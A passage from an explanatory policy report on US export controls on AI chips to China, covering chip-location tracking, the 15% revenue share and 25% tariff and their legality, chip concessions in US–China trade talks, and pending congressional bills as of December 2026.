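|---|---|---|
| Ban on sales | Direct orders from China; any banned chip found there is suspect | Chips resold after a lawful sale elsewhere; rented chips |
| Customer checks | Chinese owners, sanctioned companies, missing records, refused inspections | False answers; anything that happens after the check |
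| Location tracking | A working chip in the wrong country, or one that has stopped reporting | Who is using the chip, and for what |

A complete ban makes illegal sales easier for investigators to recognise. If they find a B200 in Shanghai, they know that something has gone wrong, but with an H200 they first have to work out whether it is one of the hundreds of thousands that BIS has licensed.

Nvidia built software to track its chips more than a year after journalists began documenting large-scale smuggling. By December 2025 it had a tool that estimates which country a chip is in, partly from how long messages between computers take, according to Szkutak (2025), in *Nvidia is reportedly testing tracking software as chip smuggling rumors swirl*. It planned to offer the tool for Blackwell chips first and to let customers decide whether to use it. The physics behind such a check is simple.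 Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so:

greatest possible distance = 200,000 km/s × time until the reply arrives ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a computer in Kuala Lumpur within ten milliseconds, it must be less than 1,000 kilometres away, so it cannot be in China. A slow response is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, because the network may be busy.

Nvidia later promised to require foreign chip-rental companies like Megaspeed to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. It has also created two senior compliance posts and a board committee on export controls. These changes are too recent to have produced results.

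Location tracking would not have settled the question of Megaspeed's unopened boxes, because a chip has to be running to report its position. It could have flagged the chips later if someone had installed them in Shanghai. It would not have detected Moonshot's alleged use of GB300s in Thailand, because the software would have correctly reported that the chips were in Thailand. Only the data centre's customer records could have shown who was using them.

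Licensed sales inside China have the same problem. Tracking could confirm that Tencent's H200s were still at the address on the licence, but not whether a supplier to the Chinese military was renting them. BIS relies on the Chinese buyer to screen its own customers, as conditions published in the Federal Register require, but American officials would struggle to check whether it did.

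## Money, trade bargaining and who decides

Hawks and safety-minded advocates also share the objection that a security control should not be for sale, and they would still object even if BIS could check every licensed H200 in China. The government takes a share of the money from these sales, and it has discussed chips in the same negotiations as tariffs and minerals. A payment to the US Treasury doesn't make a chip any less useful to China's army, and if the chip wouldn't help the army, critics can ask why the seller needs a licence at all.

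Defenders can answer that many sales fall between those cases and carry a small risk that money or a trade concession might outweigh. The price should then depend on the risk, but Trump set the first price by haggling. He told Jensen Huang "I want you to pay us as a country something", asked for 20% and settled for 15%, according to Maginative's *NVIDIA and AMD to Give U.S. 15% of China AI‑Chip Revenue*.

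### From a share of sales to a tariff

Under the August 2025 arrangement, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and MI308 in China, in return for export licences. Fortune (2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the arrangement a "beta test" that other industries might follow. He also argued that these chips raised no national security concerns. That claim answers the charge that Washington was selling security, but it also removes the reason for requiring licences, which were all the government had to offer in return for the 15%.

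Officials announced the arrangement before they had worked out its legal basis. A White House spokesperson said its legality and mechanics were still being "ironed out", according to Tom's Hardware. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government expected the money but had not published a regulation requiring it.

Trump raised the rate to 25% for the H200, and officials turned the charge into an import tariff on chips arriving from Taiwan for testing (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The tariff relies on the January 2026 export rule, which offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, so Nvidia must bring the chips into the country first.

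The tariff applies to almost nothing else. According to Pillsbury, it covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second, a range that fits the H200. A second narrow range fits AMD's MI325X. Importers pay no tariff on chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and most other domestic uses. They can't reclaim the duty when they re-export the chips, though they often can with other tariffs.

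The government does not appear to have published how much it has collected. The table shows how much each charge would raise at different trade volumes, assuming the price of $27,000 per H200 reported in December 2025.

| Trade | Value | Rate | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 | about $50 million | 15% | about $7.5 million |
| Licensed Hopper sales in the quarter to October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 25% | $600 million |
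| The 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong | $16.2 billion | 25% | about $4 billion |
| All 880,000 chips approved by May 2026, if they were H200s | $23.8 billion | 25% | about $5.9 billion |

The true amounts could be much lower. Customs officers may value a chip at less than its final selling price, and Pillsbury notes that importers might avoid the duty with a temporary import bond, which lets goods enter for testing and then leave. If Nvidia paid the tariff, it paid when the chips entered the United States, so it may have paid on H200s in Hong Kong that it had not yet sold.

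Even $5.9 billion is only about 0.1% of the federal government's annual revenue, so the money is unlikely to explain the policy. It could still influence individual decisions, because a government that takes a percentage of sales earns more by approving more chips, and more expensive ones. Trump refused to allow Blackwell sales, which suggests that this incentive did not decide everything.

The Tax Policy Center warned in 2025 that a charge on chip exports would probably increase smuggling. The 25% tariff alone would not make smuggled chips cheaper than legal ones. If Nvidia added the full tariff to its price, an H200 would cost about $33,750, while a smuggled one at one and a half times Nvidia's pre-tariff price would cost $40,500. But the tariff does narrow the price difference, and smugglers do not vet buyers.

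### Whether the charges are legal

The Constitution forbids export taxes: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Erik Jensen, a tax scholar at Case Western Reserve University, told Fortune (2025) that he could not see what the 15% was if not a tax. The government may charge exporters for a service, such as docking at a port it runs, but he did not think the chip payments fit that description. The Supreme Court has applied this exception strictly. In 1998 it struck down a charge on cargo leaving American ports, which Congress had called a user fee, because the charge "bears the indicia of a tax", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?*.

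An opinion piece in Gulf Today (2025) noted that the administration tried to present the 15% as something other than a tax. The administration could point out that both companies had agreed to pay, although they needed the government's permission to sell. Reason (2025) quoted a former export control official who saw "bribery or blackmail, or both" in the deal, but its article said the deal might survive legal scrutiny. The Cato Institute saw a stronger defence in the fact that Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, since a chip shipped directly from there to China is arguably not "exported from any State".

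The Constitution allows import duties, and the administration relied on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security, to collect the 25% as a tariff. But chips that enter the United States for testing are then exported from an American state, so the defence based on geography no longer works. According to heise online's *AI Chips for China*, the Supreme Court has held that taxes which "directly burden the export process" are illegal. Since the tariff exempts nearly every domestic use and allows no refund on re-export, a challenger could argue that it is in effect an export tax. The government could reply that it is an import duty in form, and that courts usually defer to presidents on Section 232. It would still have to explain why importing an H200 for testing before export to China threatens national security.

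The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also bars the government from charging a fee in connection with an export licence application. The ban applies wherever the chips ship from, so it is a clearer obstacle to the 15% than the Constitution is. Thea Kendler, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under Biden, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the legal authority for the 15% was "murky", even if the payments were side deals outside the licensing process. For the 25% tariff, the government can say that customs officers are collecting a duty and BIS is charging nothing. Lawfare, a legal publication, argues that the 25% is still an illegal fee, because Trump's statements suggest that BIS would not have issued the licences without it.

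A court may never decide any of this, because Nvidia and AMD accepted the terms and have little reason to sue. Lawfare suggests others could sue, including rival chipmakers, American AI companies that compete with the Chinese buyers, and customers whose orders are delayed by sales to China. They would have to show that the sales harmed them, which is difficult when so few H200s have reached Chinese developers.

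### Chips in the trade talks

The US government has also used chips to seek concessions from China. China's strongest leverage is its supply of rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for the magnets in cars, missiles and many other products. China refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025, the month Washington stopped H20 sales, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of these metals, and some American factories soon ran short of magnets. Negotiators meeting in London in June agreed that China would allow more rare earth exports and that the United States would relax some of its own restrictions. A few weeks later Washington reversed its decision on the H20, which had also been part of the talks.

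In October 2025 Beijing announced much wider export controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce in South Korea on 30 October. China suspended the new controls for a year, while the United States cut some tariffs and suspended its rule extending Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed company. Washington had therefore already suspended one security measure as part of a trade deal when Trump approved H200 sales to China less than six weeks later. There is no public sign that Beijing gave anything specific in return for that approval.

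The two governments moved the end of the truce from 10 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in September and hosted Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the remote-access rule took effect. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported the next day that analysts saw the new chip restrictions and the unfinished tariff deal as threats to the improvement in relations.

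Supporters of using chips as leverage can argue that Washington needs something to offer while China controls critical minerals. Tariffs hurt American importers as well as Chinese exporters, whereas letting China buy an older chip may do the United States little harm. Officials who think the H200 is safe to sell would lose nothing by asking for a concession in return.

Beijing restricted purchases of both the H20 and the H200, so it can't have valued permission to buy them very much. Chinese developers were already using rented chips, however, when BIS restricted access to them. That restriction gave Washington a bargaining chip, because Beijing might make concessions to regain access. For the same reason, hawks worry that a US negotiator will agree to restore it.

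The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports that some former officials were concerned that Washington was negotiating security decisions in exchange for trade concessions or revenue. They pointed out that earlier administrations had rejected Chinese attempts to bargain on those terms. Refusing has a practical purpose, because if restricting rare earths wins relief from chip controls once, Beijing has a reason to restrict them again when it wants another control lifted.

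The US concession also lasts longer than China's. China can stop mineral shipments whenever it likes, but a Chinese company that receives an H200 can keep using it for years. Suppose Washington sells 100,000 chips in return for a year's supply of rare earths. At the end of the year it has to bargain for the minerals again, and China still has the chips. Washington could reduce this problem by offering rented access to chips instead of selling them, because it can cut off that access.

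Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said during Xi's September visit that Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". A White House spokesman replied that Biden had let critical technologies flow overseas and called Trump's export controls the most rigorous in modern history, according to Roll Call. Biden did let Nvidia sell the H20, which met the performance limit his officials had set, but they did not charge for permission or offer it in trade talks.

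### Divisions among officials

BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the remote-access rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow's response: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". According to The Business Times, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had reportedly led criticism within the cabinet of how Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who oversees BIS, enforced the controls, while the White House publicly supported Lutnick. BIS may have wanted to distance itself from the rule, or the Treasury may have wanted credit for it.

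Bessent had praised the 15% arrangement a year earlier and was a lead negotiator in the trade talks that the new rule put at risk, so the Treasury wasn't simply the hawkish department and Commerce the lenient one. He may have thought that selling China old chips was acceptable but letting its companies rent the newest ones was not. That view is consistent, but it doesn't explain why the administration waited until November 2026 to restrict rentals.

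Lutnick's critics have focused on Megaspeed, the Singapore company that officials suspected of diverting chips. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated it for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department said it had followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, asked him to testify in December. Neither inquiry had produced findings by 4 December.

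### Huang's access and his return

Huang met Trump shortly before the 15% arrangement, and again in the weeks before Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act and Trump approved the H200. The Korea Times reported that Huang told senators he had given $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom and attended a $1 million dinner at Mar-a-Lago. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says the ballroom gift came months before the H200 approval. KIOS reported that, according to Meeks, Nvidia's general counsel told lawmakers Huang had also travelled with Trump in China.

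None of this proves that Huang bought a decision. Officials had their own arguments for selling the H200, and Trump kept refusing to let Nvidia sell Blackwell. But BIS keeps its reasons for individual licences confidential, so outsiders have little evidence to rule out favouritism. The payments to the government make this harder, because an official can defend a sale as raising public money even when the decision is a favour to the company.

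Trump's part in Huang's reinstatement raised the same suspicion. Nvidia's shares rose by a third afterwards, and the Democracy Defenders Fund, an advocacy group critical of Trump, estimated that this added about $15 million to his wealth, according to JawaPos' *Trump dan Kongres AS Bersitegang Soal Ekspor Cip Nvidia* (2026). Huang testified that he had not known Trump held a stake in Nvidia. He said Trump had called twice after the resignation to ask about Huang's family, and that he did not believe Trump expected anything in return for helping him (The Korea Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* (2026)). Five Democratic senators said Americans "deserve to know why the president intervened in this extraordinary manner".

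Huang's return had not led to looser controls by 4 December. The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed on the day he was reinstated, and a week later Nvidia said it was open to limits set by Congress. The scandal most clearly affected Republicans in Congress, most of whom had said little when Trump approved the H200. By November the Senate majority leader, John Thune, was saying that new limits were highly probable.

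### What the bills would do

Five bills would move some of these decisions from the president to Congress or write them into law. The table shows the status of each bill on 4 December 2026.

| Bill | What it would do | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Make chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to countries such as China | Congress left it out of the 2025 defence bill |
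| AI OVERWATCH Act | Let Congress review and block licences; a revised version would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or renting them to it | Passed a House committee in January 2026; part of a planned Senate amendment to the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking on advanced chips and reports of suspected diversion | Passed a House committee 42–0 in March 2026; part of the same Senate amendment |
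| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict chip-making machines for China | Part of the same Senate amendment |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give the Commerce Department clear authority over rented chips | Congress has not passed it; supporters want it in the defence bill |

The January 2026 rule already includes part of the GAIN AI Act, since an exporter must show that its H200 sales to China won't delay American orders. But BIS can remove that condition by changing its own rule, which it couldn't do if the condition were set by statute.

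The original AI OVERWATCH Act would require officials to certify a sale to Congress 30 days before BIS approved the licence. This follows the model for arms sales, which Congress can stop only if both chambers pass a resolution that the president can veto. From January, the Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, they would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto, so a president determined to sell could usually do so. The ban in the revised version would be stronger, because Congress would not have to vote against each sale.

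The Chip Security Act has the broadest support in Congress, but the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, asked congressional leaders in September to keep it out of the defence bill. The council argued that tracking would make foreign customers distrust American products. Beijing had cited American tracking proposals when it questioned the H20's security in July 2025. But Nvidia weakened the council's argument on 30 November by promising to require tracking at some of its foreign customers.

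Under the MATCH Act, the Commerce and State departments would ask allies to stop their companies supplying chip-making machines to China. If an ally refused, the United States would apply its own controls to that ally's companies. Roll Call reported that the Dutch government has objected on behalf of ASML, which makes these machines. The bill does not restrict Nvidia's sales, as The Standard points out, and could help Nvidia by holding back Huawei. But it is harder to ask the Netherlands to give up sales for security while the United States is taking a 25% cut of AI chip sales to China.

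The Remote Access Security Act overlaps with BIS's November rule. If Congress passed the act, opponents would find it harder to argue in court that BIS has no power over rented computing.

### The defence bill and Trump's position

Supporters want to add these measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense policy bill that Congress passes nearly every year. The House passed its version in July 2026 without chip limits, though Speaker Mike Johnson now wants to add them. The Senate had not passed its own version. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, had agreed to include the Chip Security, MATCH and AI OVERWATCH Acts in a large package of amendments. The two chambers would then have to agree on a single text, and they had not published one by 4 December.

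Trump had not taken an official position on the proposed limits by 30 November, according to JawaPos, which cited The Hill, but a Senate aide said the administration had sent several rounds of comments on the Chip Security Act. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wanted the military spending, including money for the war with Iran. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%. He may be optimistic, since his group campaigns on AI risk.

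Opponents of the chip provisions wanted Congress to pass the NDAA without them. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argued that this would protect American technology and the AI chip industry. The Chinese embassy had objected when the three bills became part of the Senate's plans in July, calling on the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

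Any bill that this Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and Republicans have a reason to settle terms before the Democrats take control of both chambers. The trade truce expires a week later, on 10 January. Trump would have less to offer in any talks on extending it if Congress had banned sales of the most advanced chips to China. But a ban could also help him, because it would be harder for China to pressure him for chips he could not legally offer.

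### Whether Congress is too slow

Opponents of these bills can argue that Congress is the wrong body to decide which chips to control, because the technology moves faster than legislation. Rubin, Nvidia's leading chip in 2026, has nearly nine times the TPP of the H200, its leading chip in 2024. Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act 18 months after members introduced it in May 2025. The administration stopped H20 sales shortly before the bill appeared, and during those 18 months it allowed them again, approved H200 sales and restricted rented chips. Chipmakers can also design around limits fixed in law. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 around BIS's 2022 limits, and BIS took a year to close the gap, while Congress might have taken several.

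Congress can avoid much of this by writing the policy into law and leaving the numbers to BIS. It could, for example, prohibit sales of chips above a certain share of the best American chip's performance and have BIS recalculate the limit each year. If the share were 15%, the H200 would have been banned when it was new but would be legal to sell now, because its TPP is about 11% of Rubin's. Nvidia itself proposed in November that officials revise the limits as chips improve. But officials who set the numbers can also loosen them, and many members want a law because they distrust those officials.

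The executive branch has been slow too. It left the AI Diffusion Rule in the regulations for a year and a half after promising not to enforce it, and it blacklisted Megaspeed 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to the company. When the administration acted quickly, it sometimes reversed itself within months, which made it harder for companies and allied governments to plan. A law would be harder to change or to concede at a summit.

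BIS would still have to enforce whatever Congress passed. If Congress required location reports, for example, someone at BIS would have to read them and act when a chip turned up in the wrong place. The Business Times notes that both parties consider the agency short of experts, and that laws an administration carries out reluctantly "tend to bend".
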